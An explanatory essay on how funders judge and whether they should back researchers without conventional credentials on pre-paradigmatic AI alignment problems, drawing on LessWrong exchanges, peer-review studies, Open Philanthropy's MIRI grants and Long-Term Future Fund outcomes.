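# Funding Unconventional Researchers on Pre-Paradigmatic AI Safety Problems

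## What the dispute is about and where it began

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it, AI alignment, is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Foundations, smaller funds, governments and AI companies all pay for this research. Deciding whom to fund is unusually hard for some alignment problems, because researchers have no shared method for solving them and no shared test of success. A grant-maker therefore cannot easily tell from a proposal whether its author will make progress.

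The usual fallback is credentials, meaning the degrees, posts, publications and affiliations that people take as evidence of ability. These are an awkward fit for AI safety, since much of the field grew up outside universities. Researchers who feared that AI might end human civilisation built their own intellectual ecosystem. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says they left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Should funders back people without the usual credentials, and how would those people find out that a funder was willing to?

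### The exchange on LessWrong

Both questions came up in a few comments under a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Chris Leong published the post, *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, on 7 December 2021. It contains notes from conversations with about sixteen people on how newcomers become working researchers. Leong had been reluctant to take up the time of really senior people, and warned that the interviewees were not a random sample.

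One interviewee, JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, said that some people are capable but "unassessably so". His organisation connected newcomers with colleagues and mentors. Many such people never apply, for instance because an application may require a PhD. People typically become assessable by earning an undergraduate degree, then a master's in machine learning, then a doctorate, which takes a long time.

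A commenter asked whether this described organisations that do alignment work with machine learning or grant-makers in general. The commenter had no objection to the academic route for people who would work under lead researchers on machine learning, but said it seemed "totally insane" as a filter on who should be "fed and housed" while attempting very difficult pre-paradigmatic problems.

Hepburn conceded much of this. In his reply, collected on LessWrong in *All of JJ Hepburn's Comments + Replies*, he was no longer sure what he had meant, but thought he had probably used the PhD as an example of a path to credentials. He believed that a PhD is not necessary, and that university credentials are not the filter for people working on these problems and should not be. He also believed that people often have abilities they cannot signal, and that universities are a very inefficient way to acquire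 either the ability or the signal. Reviewers use credentials anyway, he said, because assessing people properly takes a lot of work, while a degree is easy to check and everyone understands it. He added that credentials are often necessary and rarely sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that they are not now the filter. Perhaps he meant that no rule requires a degree but that people without one seldom get through.

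The commenter replied that if the bottleneck is whether young people believe they will somehow get funding to work on the really hard problems, funders need to signal that they would pay for that work. When a funder considers credentials, even as one factor among others, those young people will by default conclude that it will not "do something weird with their money". The commenter argued that funders should be much more willing to tell someone with a PhD and boring ideas that they are looking for people who work on the hard parts.

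### Four claims in one comment

A funder could accept some of this and reject the rest, because the comment contains four separate claims.

Hepburn and the commenter nearly agreed on only one point, that credentials are a poor filter for this kind of work, though for different reasons. Hepburn complained that degrees miss able people, which applies to any field, while the commenter's complaint was specific to problems that nobody knows how to solve. The commenter may even have conceded too much about the value of credentials for machine-learning jobs. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Leong about a bootcamp that turned strong Python programmers into machine-learning engineers, and said that experience building websites could be surprisingly useful. His laboratory expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer for every researcher. This evidence suggests that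 a doctorate is a poor filter for machine-learning jobs too. A funder might still answer that credentials only need to work better than the other filters it can afford.

The commenter's claim about the bottleneck is conditional, but Leong's interviews give it some support. Toon, who had worked on a defunct project called RAISE, felt well placed to try alignment research but would not risk wasting six months. He thought people seemed to believe one had to be "the next Einstein" to deserve money for learning the field. Richard, a funded researcher who had since left, named money as the biggest barrier. But Hepburn suspected that money was not what kept the main organisations small, and Logan, who had funding to study another researcher's work, thought the main bottleneck was getting from concern about alignment to a correct framework for thinking about it. Elsewhere in the comments, someone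 suggested that young people held back because much of AI's old guard was still extremely sceptical of the subject. Adam Shimi of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams, made the most useful correction. He thought initial funding was easy to get, but that there was no plan for funding people over the long term outside the laboratories. If he was right, the promise of one grant would not change many minds, because young people would need to believe that more funding would follow.

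Another claim is that relying on credentials "at all" is itself a signal. A young person with an odd project can't see a funder's deliberations, only its application form and list of past grants. If both favour degrees, she concludes that the funder wants safe choices. She may then stay away, or make the project safer before she applies. Either way, the funder never receives the odd proposal or learns that it put anyone off. The mechanism is plausible, and applicants do react to how funders treat them. Hepburn knew people who had received no feedback from the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, and would not apply again. But nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how strongly young people react to credentials in particular. The words "at all" also make the claim stronger than it needs to be, because a funder can count a degree in someone's favour and still publish examples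 of people it funded without one.

The last claim is that funders should turn away credentialed applicants whose ideas are dull. This would make the signal believable, because the funder would be giving up grants that nobody would ever blame it for making. But to follow this policy, funders must be able to recognise dull ideas. A funder that can do this reliably has little use for credentials in the first place, and one that cannot will turn away competent people because of its own taste. Each such refusal risks a false negative, where a funder rejects someone who would have succeeded. Hepburn thought reviewers were keener to avoid false positives, where they fund someone who achieves nothing, since they must at least be able to justify whom they pick.

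How many people to fund remains an open question. One of Leong's anonymous interviewees would have funded anyone with the aptitude to understand the concepts and the will to really try. The interviewee calculated that $10 billion would buy about 166,000 years of research at $60,000 a year, while the field was getting perhaps 200 years' worth annually. But the $10 billion was an estimate of all the money that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, might have access to, and AI safety organisations had far less. Hepburn was more cautious. He thought that funders who lowered the bar would need to isolate the extra researchers somehow, perhaps in a separate office, to keep them from pulling the community down.

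People in the exchange tend to conflate two kinds of "unconventional researcher", those who lack the usual credentials and those whose approach lies outside the established research agendas. Someone can be one without being the other, like a professor with very strange ideas or a self-taught 20-year-old with the same ideas as everybody else. Another comment under the post described someone who hears that the field is pre-paradigmatic, sets out to think for herself, and then thinks outside the box in just the way she already knew how to. The commenter wrote that most people's idea generation is "surprisingly unsurprising". Dropping a degree requirement therefore brings in more people but does not by itself bring in new approaches.

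### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

The term "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a whole scientific community accepts as its model. Researchers learn from it which questions are worth asking, how to answer them and when an answer is good enough. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools work side by side and each argues from its own foundations. Kuhn's examples include the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin, when experimenters had plenty of observations but disagreed about which ones a theory had to explain. A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose researchers do not yet agree on its central questions, methods or standards of success.

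In an established science, a doctorate shows that its holder has mastered the field's model problems and can solve new ones of the same kind. In a field without shared model problems, it still shows persistence and technical skill, but it is much weaker evidence of insight into the problem. One of Leong's interviewees made a similar point about seniority, saying that insofar as AI safety is pre-paradigmatic, senior people may not have more insight than junior ones.

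Kuhn also remarked that the people who invent new paradigms have almost always been very young or very new to the field they change. This gives only limited support for funding outsiders, because Kuhn was writing about fields that already had a paradigm, and someone new to a field may be highly credentialed in another.

Two examples show the difference from a grant-maker's side of the desk. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, done with a view to aligning very capable AI. One of its questions is whether a highly capable system must have a fixed goal. A discussion in *After finishing MATS 2, I believed this*, on LessWrong, separates two things that "goal-directed" might mean:

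- The system has one fixed goal and works capably towards it in every context.
- The system can work capably towards goals, but which goal it pursues, if any, may depend on the context.

One participant held that high capability implies only context-dependent goals, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. The other partly agreed, but thought context-dependent goals were unstable. An applicant might ask for two years to find out who is right. She would need a definition of "goal" that both sides accept, then an argument about systems that nobody has built, then reason to think the argument's assumptions will hold for real systems. Competent readers can disagree at every step. If she comes back with fifty pages of definitions, the funder can't quickly tell whether they are useful groundwork or wasted effort.

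Empirical alignment research, by contrast, tests safety methods on existing AI models. Janus, an interviewee from the research group EleutherAI, suggested a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to train the language model GPT-3 to give honest medical advice. The organisers could write questions with known answers and score every entry on them. The result would be legible, meaning easy for an outsider to assess. But it would not show whether the winning method would work on a much more capable model. Critics call a preference for such projects streetlighting, which means working on the problems that are easiest to make progress on instead of those that matter most. Still, a funder would know within months which entrants were good at the task.

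### Whether the label still fits

People disagree about whether alignment is still pre-paradigmatic in 2026. Those who think it is can point to a long record of disagreement over fundamentals. Eight days after Leong's post, *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) sorted the field into agendas that look a good deal like Kuhn's rival schools, since they rested on different threat models (accounts of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe) and different beliefs about how AI would develop. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, reported more opposition than the interviewer expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The field seemed more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. However, those interviews are over two years old and concerned strategy, and researchers can disagree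 about where AI is heading while agreeing on what a good experiment is.

By contrast, a large part of the field now does something close to ordinary science. *Talent needs in technical AI safety* defines its subject as research that mainly studies "the current technological paradigm", and prefers theory strongly grounded in experiments. Newcomers to this work can learn known techniques, run them on an existing model and have peers check the results. A commenter objected that the definition excludes theoretical mathematics and, more importantly, careful speculative philosophy, and suggested calling the narrower category "prosaic".

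The two sides partly mean different things by "paradigm". A technological paradigm is a way of building AI, and researchers can all study the same kind of system without sharing a standard for what would make a far more capable one safe. The label "pre-paradigmatic" therefore fits some problems much better than others. It best fits what some researchers call the core alignment problems, which they think someone must solve before AI far more capable than humans can be safe. Researchers disagree about which problems these are, and those who expect today's methods to carry over will think few problems still deserve the label. Pre-paradigmatic research can also be empirical. Kuhn's early electricians ran experiments all the time, and a comment in Adam Scholl's LessWrong discussions cites the historical role of empirical engagement in non-paradigmatic research.

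### Who the funders are

Funders differ in how much they can spend and whom they answer to. A large foundation such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) can support whole organisations for years and employs staff to choose them. Outsiders may find its thinking hard to follow. A speaker in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* complained that nobody there now writes the kind of blog its co-founder Holden Karnofsky used to write. A fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many to individuals. Hepburn has criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for struggling to serve several kinds of applicant at once, including those who need money fast, and for crowding out new funders.

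In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion, so one person's judgement can be enough to get a project funded. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grant-maker gives as one reason for a $25,000 grant to a research programme that large AI safety funders had drifted away from agent foundations and from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A government programme spends public money and has to show that it chose fairly, so it tends to use written criteria and review panels. It often begins with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that states what the funder wants to fund and how to apply, though private funders issue these too. An AI company can offer outside researchers access to its models as well as money, but it has a commercial interest in which safety problems get attention.

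## How credentials screen applicants, and whom they miss

Funders that invite applications usually get more than they can study closely. Few people can judge alignment research, and reviewing applications takes time from their own work. One interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* thought the field had a vetting bottleneck. When another suggested a tournament to identify talent, Leong replied that the judges might need to be pretty senior, and that senior people's time is valuable. So most funders screen applications by something quick to check, such as a degree, before reading any closely.

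Hepburn saw what quick sorting misses when he advertised a role and then talked to the applicants, including people he had rejected. Some applications left out or buried facts that would have changed the ranking. An applicant might mention belonging to a group, for instance, and turn out to have founded it. One person had assumed that Hepburn would look them up online. A better form or a ten-minute call would fix cases like these. It would do less for the people he called capable but "unassessably so", whose evidence, such as "I read Less Wrong a lot", can't be put on an application.

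Hepburn also described what he called tournament effects. Someone who comes 53rd when there are 50 places is practically as good as the person who came 50th. But she reaches the next stage without a prestigious name on her CV, and the next selectors can't see how narrowly she missed. Each rejection makes the next place harder to get, and Hepburn thought people often got only one chance to succeed.

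Fear of funding a failure makes reviewers rely on credentials more than the effort of assessing applicants alone would justify. A failed grant stays on the funder's public list, while the funder usually never learns that a rejected applicant would have done well. If a professor's project fails, the reviewer can point to the professor's record, but a reviewer who backed an unknown has no such excuse.

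### What it costs to look further

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them can do useful work on the problem. Of those 10, 4 hold the credential, as do 100 of the other 990. A full assessment costs $500 a person, and we assume for now that it is always accurate.

| | The 104 people with the credential | The 896 people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of assessing them all | $52,000 | $448,000 |
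| Capable people found | 4 | 6 |
| Cost per capable person found | $13,000 | about $75,000 |

The credential is a useful filter here, since nearly 4% of the people who hold it are capable, compared with fewer than 1% of those who don't. It also misses most of the capable people. Both can be true at once, though people who argue about credentials often seem to think otherwise. Such a pool can form without prejudice. If a career path has three stages and a capable person has a 74% chance of passing each, only about 40% of capable people will complete it.

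Assessing everyone costs $500,000 and finds all 10 capable people. That is $448,000 more for 6 more people, or about $75,000 each. The extra spending is worthwhile if a capable person's work is worth at least $75,000 more than the grant that supports it, and if the money would not do more good elsewhere. At $60,000 a year, the salary one of Leong's interviewees assumed, the same $448,000 would buy about seven and a half more years of work from the four people already found. A funder should keep searching if it believes the problem needs many independent attempts, but not if it already has more good credentialed applicants than it can afford.

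The relative cost gap is smaller when the grant itself is included. With a first-year grant of $60,000, a capable researcher costs $73,000 in total if she has the credential and about $135,000 if she doesn't.

But all of this assumes perfect assessors. If they instead recognised 80% of capable people and wrongly approved 5% of everyone else, they would approve about 8 people with the credential, 3 of them capable, and about 49 without it, fewer than 5 of them capable. If everyone approved got $60,000, the funder would spend about $170,000 for each capable researcher with the credential and about $710,000 for each one without. Most of that $710,000 would go to people who achieve nothing. The case for looking beyond credentials therefore depends much more on how accurate the assessors are than on what they charge.

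### How accurately experts judge proposals

The largest body of evidence on this comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, where panels of scientists score each application. A 2015 analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 compared grants from the same panel and year, controlling for applicants' past publications, degrees, earlier grants and institutions. Even with these controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The panels had evidently noticed something in the proposals that was not in the CVs. Adjusting for past publications cut the citation gap from about 20% to 15%, but also adjusting for degrees and institutions barely changed it, so the panels' accuracy did not come from rewarding famous universities.

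A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

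Both results can be right. Panels may be able to separate strong applications from weak ones but be nearly unable to rank the strong ones, and there can be a real average difference even when individual grants vary enormously. The difficulty of ranking strong applications matters more to a funder, because the hard decisions are among applications that all look good.

Citation counts over a few years also undervalue highly novel papers. A World Economic Forum article (2016) describes a study of 773,311 papers from 2001, in which the highly novel ones, about 11% of the total, often went a long time with few citations. A panel that backed such work might look less accurate than it was if judged by those counts.

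Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided the yardstick problem by studying the scores themselves. They ran their experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. The experimenters measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's standard medical keywords had never appeared together in the literature. They estimated that moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points on a ten-point scale. The drop occurred mainly among the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

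This finding is weaker than people who quote it sometimes imply. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the estimate depends on statistical controls, which were available for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without those controls, the penalty shrinks to about a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. They did assign reviewers at random, so they have firmer evidence that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by about one point across the full range, probably because experts see more of the flaws. The reviewers never saw applicants' names, so hiding credentials would not have removed either effect.

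Newer work has looked at risk as well as novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 cycles of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants NIH renewed. They measured risk in four ways:

- whether a grant's results were extreme successes or failures
- whether the results disrupted earlier work
- whether the investigator had moved away from her previous research
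- whether the topic stood apart from what others in the field were studying.

On every measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, with gaps of 4 to 11 percentage points. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt add that the penalty is larger for new investigators. However, novelty by itself was associated with more renewals. This is hard to reconcile with the medical-school experiment, unless reviewers are more receptive to a new idea when its author has already completed a grant, as everyone in the renewal data had. The data are observational, and some penalty for risk may be sensible.

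Several features of the review process could produce such a penalty. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. NIH reviewers score five criteria and then give an overall mark, with no formula to connect them. In the plan for a field experiment in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) points out that this mixes up how risky a project is with how much it might return. According to *Choose Your Moments*, averaging scores also hurts novel ideas, because they seldom get high marks from everyone. A proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 2 averages 7.3 and loses to one with three 8s.

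*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports the experiment that bears most directly on credentials, run in a 2018 Dutch competition for early-career awards of €800,000. The Dutch Research Council recruited extra panellists and gave a random half of them each applicant's CV and full proposal. The rest got the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Panellists with the full proposal put pairs of applications in the same order as a regular panel member 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those with the summary, a difference that was not statistically significant. When two panellists had both read the full proposals, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53.4% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They agreed on which CV was better 59.7% of the time.

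The test may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and panellists may have got most of what they needed from the summary. Even so, it seems that reviewers who cannot agree about ideas decide largely on the CV, although they don't agree much about CVs either.

### What carries over to a field without settled standards

These studies provide almost no evidence about people without credentials, because hardly any were in the data. Nearly every NIH applicant has a doctorate in medicine or science, so a funder can't learn from the studies how many capable people its degree requirement excludes.

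Medical researchers share methods and broadly agree on what a good experiment is, yet their review panels can still barely rank the better proposals. Reviewers of agent foundations would probably do no better, since they may disagree about whether the question is worth asking. The error rates assumed in the worked example therefore look optimistic. That strengthens the case for screening by credentials, because every wrong approval costs a grant. But credentials are also weaker evidence in a pre-paradigmatic field, so both credentials and expert review are unreliable, and the funder has no obvious way to tell which is worse. This is a large part of the reason for interest in alternatives such as lotteries and trial projects.

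Low scores are also harder to interpret, because they might reflect a poor idea or only an unfamiliar one. The medical reviewers were harshest on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a plan to spend two years defining "goal" would probably fall in that fifth of any pool. They also gave lower marks to proposals close to their own work, and in a field this small, anyone expert enough to judge the plan probably works close to it.

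Reviewers who disagree about the field's central questions can still check whether a proof is valid and whether the proposed method could reach the stated goal. They can also judge whether an idea deserves investigation without deciding whether it is true. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 with far more confidence than his evidence supported, and many geologists dismissed it. They were right that the theory had serious problems, but it also suggested plenty of research that someone could have done.

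### Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had to judge research of this kind by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000. MIRI was unconventional mainly in its approach and in working outside mainstream academia. Since 2013 it had concentrated on agent foundations, because it was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without theory more principled than present-day machine learning. Open Philanthropy found few people with the right background to evaluate this research, and made an unusual effort to do so.

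MIRI chose five recent papers or results that it thought noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the reviewing of four of these. The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth, a result on "logical induction", got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda before the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

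Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper was a notable exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Another got very mixed reviews. The funder summarised its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that the agenda mattered much. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models.

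MIRI had predicted before the process began that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need much more back-and-forth than they had time for. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence, since good work would have received them too. But a group doing bad work could make the same prediction and be just as right. The funder saw no compelling way to resolve this beyond the long conversations it was already having.

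Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have paid for four to six more researchers, but Open Philanthropy rejected it mainly because of the reviews. It settled on $500,000. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), a grant record from Good Ventures, a partner foundation, dates the grant to August 2016. Some of the reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had helped bring attention to the alignment problem years before most others, and had inspired or assisted other researchers. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, noting that Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

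Little more than a year later, the funder raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction, a result no outside reviewer had seen in 2016. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. The second was that the funder had by then made more grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years.

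This could be a funder overcoming its own reviewers' conservatism, or one that kept asking until somebody said yes. The published reasons don't settle which. A neglected good idea would attract one enthusiastic opinion among many cool ones, but a mediocre idea will also find an admirer if enough people look at it. A second review from someone of equal standing would have helped to tell the two apart.

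Credentials still mattered in the decision. MIRI's researchers did not need conventional standing themselves, but they needed a reviewer who had it to vouch for them. Unconventional applicants may often get funded this way, but it works only for those who can get the attention of someone eminent.

The case also shows that a serious assessment costs far more than $500. At $50 an hour, Dewey's time alone would come to $5,000. If every assessment in the worked example cost that much, each extra capable person would cost about $750,000 to find, even if the assessors never made a mistake. An assessment that expensive made sense for an organisation that might receive millions, but nobody will pay for one to evaluate a 20-year-old who wants $60,000.

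### The case for credentials

A doctorate shows persistence, which an interview won't reveal. That persistence matters in someone who proposes to work on a problem that may give no sign of progress for a long time. Defenders of credentials can make this argument without claiming that a degree measures genius.

A doctorate also usually involves supervision. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly emphasized the word "unsupervised" in their comparison because they judged, without measuring it, that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive over the same period. Their judgement supports the value of supervision more than that of the certificate, and a person can get supervision outside a university. But a funder can verify a stranger's certificate much more easily than it can verify that someone good has been correcting her work.

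Earning a doctorate also exposes a researcher to criticism. An engineer learns that an idea is bad when the thing she builds fails to run. Someone working on the theory of systems that nobody has built gets no such correction, so she needs critics, preferably ones who aren't her friends. Doctoral students have to answer such critics. On this argument, credentials matter more in a pre-paradigmatic field, which is the reverse of what the LessWrong commenter assumed. Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI were related, and included its limited engagement with academia and its lack of hands-on machine-learning experience. The counterargument is that academic critics apply the standards of their own discipline, which may not be the ones the problem needs. A thesis committee will catch an invalid proof, but it may also talk a student out of a question because nobody in the department knows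 how to grade work on it.

Another advantage of degrees is that people can earn them without knowing anyone in the field. Adam Shimi told Leong that it was hard to get funding without personal recommendations, and he wanted a European centre partly so that someone could evaluate people outside the American and British social circles. If a funder stops looking at degrees and has no other way to judge applicants, it will probably rely more on personal connections. That would help a self-taught researcher in Berkeley with the right friends, but it could leave one in a city with no AI safety community worse off.

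## Whether bets on unproven researchers pay off

A funder that can't tell which applicants will succeed may still do well overall if one success is valuable enough to make up for many failures. Venture capitalists rely on this, since most of the companies they back disappoint and a few enormous ones produce nearly all the profit. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, explained why Open Philanthropy would often make grants on the same principle.

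Researchers are "unproven" here if they have no record of relevant research, whatever their credentials. A new PhD may be unproven, and someone who never went to graduate school may have years of good work.

### What hits-based giving asks of a funder

Open Philanthropy was prepared to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky would treat a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as equally promising to a $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieved nothing.

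Karnofsky's evidence was partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that a list of successes leaves out the failures, but replied that his examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. That limits how many philanthropists he could have chosen from, but it doesn't show how many of their other grants achieved nothing.

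Open Philanthropy gave up some ordinary safeguards. It did not insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a written case that would convince outsiders, because the best opportunities might have none of these. It also accepted some risk from relying on personal connections. Karnofsky shared a house with people who had similar interests, and he thought Open Philanthropy would lose too much by barring friends from advising him or seeking grants. It would instead disclose such ties to its decision-makers and look hard for opposing views.

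None of this justifies funding strangers. Karnofsky's ideal grant starts with a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply and is excited about a researcher whose approach few others appreciate. Others may consider the researcher a long shot, but the staff member has good reasons to disagree. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone who could fill the staff member's role for agent foundations.

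Coefficient Giving now sets stricter criteria. Its current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example of the 500 deaths and still welcomes individual researchers with speculative ideas. But the funder also looks for strong track records, and tries to fund only people with clear goals and legible outputs. If the staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude someone who wants two years to work out what "goal" should mean. The funder also warns that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

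One of the successes on the funder's list is David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which it first backed in 2017. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was already a leader in his field by 2017, but his plan to use machine learning was unproven. His success supports betting on unconventional approaches, but it provides little evidence about betting on unproven people.

A hit rate would be more informative than a list of hits. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to measure one and offered $1,500 to get it done. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the CEO struggled for years to state the funder's track record crisply, and that his team then drew up a short summary of its biggest wins. Nobody can calculate a hit rate from those wins without knowing how many bets the funder made in total.

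### How the odds add up

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to unproven researchers, and each grant independently has a 1% chance of producing an important advance. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the researchers may have read the same posts, learned from the same few people, and ended up wrong about the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all share a mistake that would make every project fail, and that otherwise each grant has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per grant is still 1%, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls to 43%, because successes now tend to occur together or not at all.

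More money does little to fix this. The table compares 100 grants with 200, and includes a case where the funder splits its grants equally between two groups whose possible blind spots are unrelated.

| | Chance of at least one success from 100 grants | From 200 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent grants | 63% | 87% |
| One pool that may share a blind spot | 43% | 49% |
| Two equal groups with separate possible blind spots | 53% | 68% |

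With a single pool, no number of grants can push the chance above 50%. The funder gains more by splitting its first 100 grants between two schools of thought than by paying for another 100 of the same kind. This supports funding unconventional approaches in particular, because funding people without degrees who all hold the same opinions would leave the funder in the middle row.

At $60,000 each, 100 grants cost $6 million. Suppose only the first success matters, because later ones would repeat it. The programme then breaks even when an advance is worth about $9.5 million if the grants succeed or fail independently, or about $13.8 million with the shared blind spot. Anyone who thinks an advance on a core alignment problem would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction will value it at much more than either amount.

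But the 1% is invented, and the calculation depends on it. If the true figure is 0.1%, 100 independent grants have less than a 10% chance of producing anything, and the break-even value rises to about $63 million. A funder would see 100 straight failures about 37% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and about 90% of the time if it were 0.1%. A run of failures that long should make the funder more pessimistic, but it wouldn't settle which figure is right.

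### What became of the 2018 and 2019 grants

There is little evidence on how speculative grants turn out, but some comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. After its leadership changed in 2018, the fund began making more grants, many to individuals with unusual projects, and some of these grants drew scathing criticism at the time. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at what became of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, after every recipient had had at least two years to produce something.

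Nuño Sempere assessed 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five others because of conflicts of interest. He wanted to find out how much an outsider could learn with little effort, so he ran brief searches on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly did not contact recipients.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
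| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, but the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If we leave out the six grants he could learn little about, 11 of the remaining 17 succeeded. Those six matter a lot because they received more money than any other group. Sempere followed up on some recipients with little online presence and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Finding nothing online is therefore weak evidence of failure, especially for work that is hard for outsiders to assess.

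These results also cover much more than alignment research. One success was Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Another was a community centre in Moscow that used $50,000 to stay open until it could support itself. Sempere published only these two assessments in detail, to spare recipients a public verdict that might be wrong. Outsiders therefore can't work out a separate success rate for people doing research on problems without agreed methods.

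Sempere's most useful finding for this question is that people with past experience of what they proposed to do seemed to do significantly better. To him, this suggested a model where people first work for free, show that they can do the work, and get paid later. The model would give funders much better information than a degree does. It would also exclude anyone who can't afford to work for free, and Sempere acknowledged that it has tradeoffs.

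Readers disagreed about whether the overall result was good. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Someone replied that the results looked so positive that the fund must be taking too little risk. The categories don't show who is right, because they rate each grant against what people expected of it rather than by how much good it did. One grant could account for nearly all the good that the 23 did, and a hits-based funder would want to identify it.

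### A known researcher and an unknown one

In 2021 the same fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that human concepts reflect real features of the world closely enough that a trained AI system would probably learn similar ones. If the hypothesis is true, such a system may be easier to align because it would already have concepts similar to ours. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), four of the six fund managers gave the application the maximum score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote.

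Wentworth already had a track record when he received this grant, so although it is a natural example of funding outside universities, it was not a bet on an unproven researcher. Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote up the grant, had read many of his posts and thought highly of them, as did two MIRI researchers. Hubinger would have supported him even without finding the new project exciting, because he thought people who had done good work should get "a sort of tenure". The case fits Sempere's model because Wentworth did research before he was funded.

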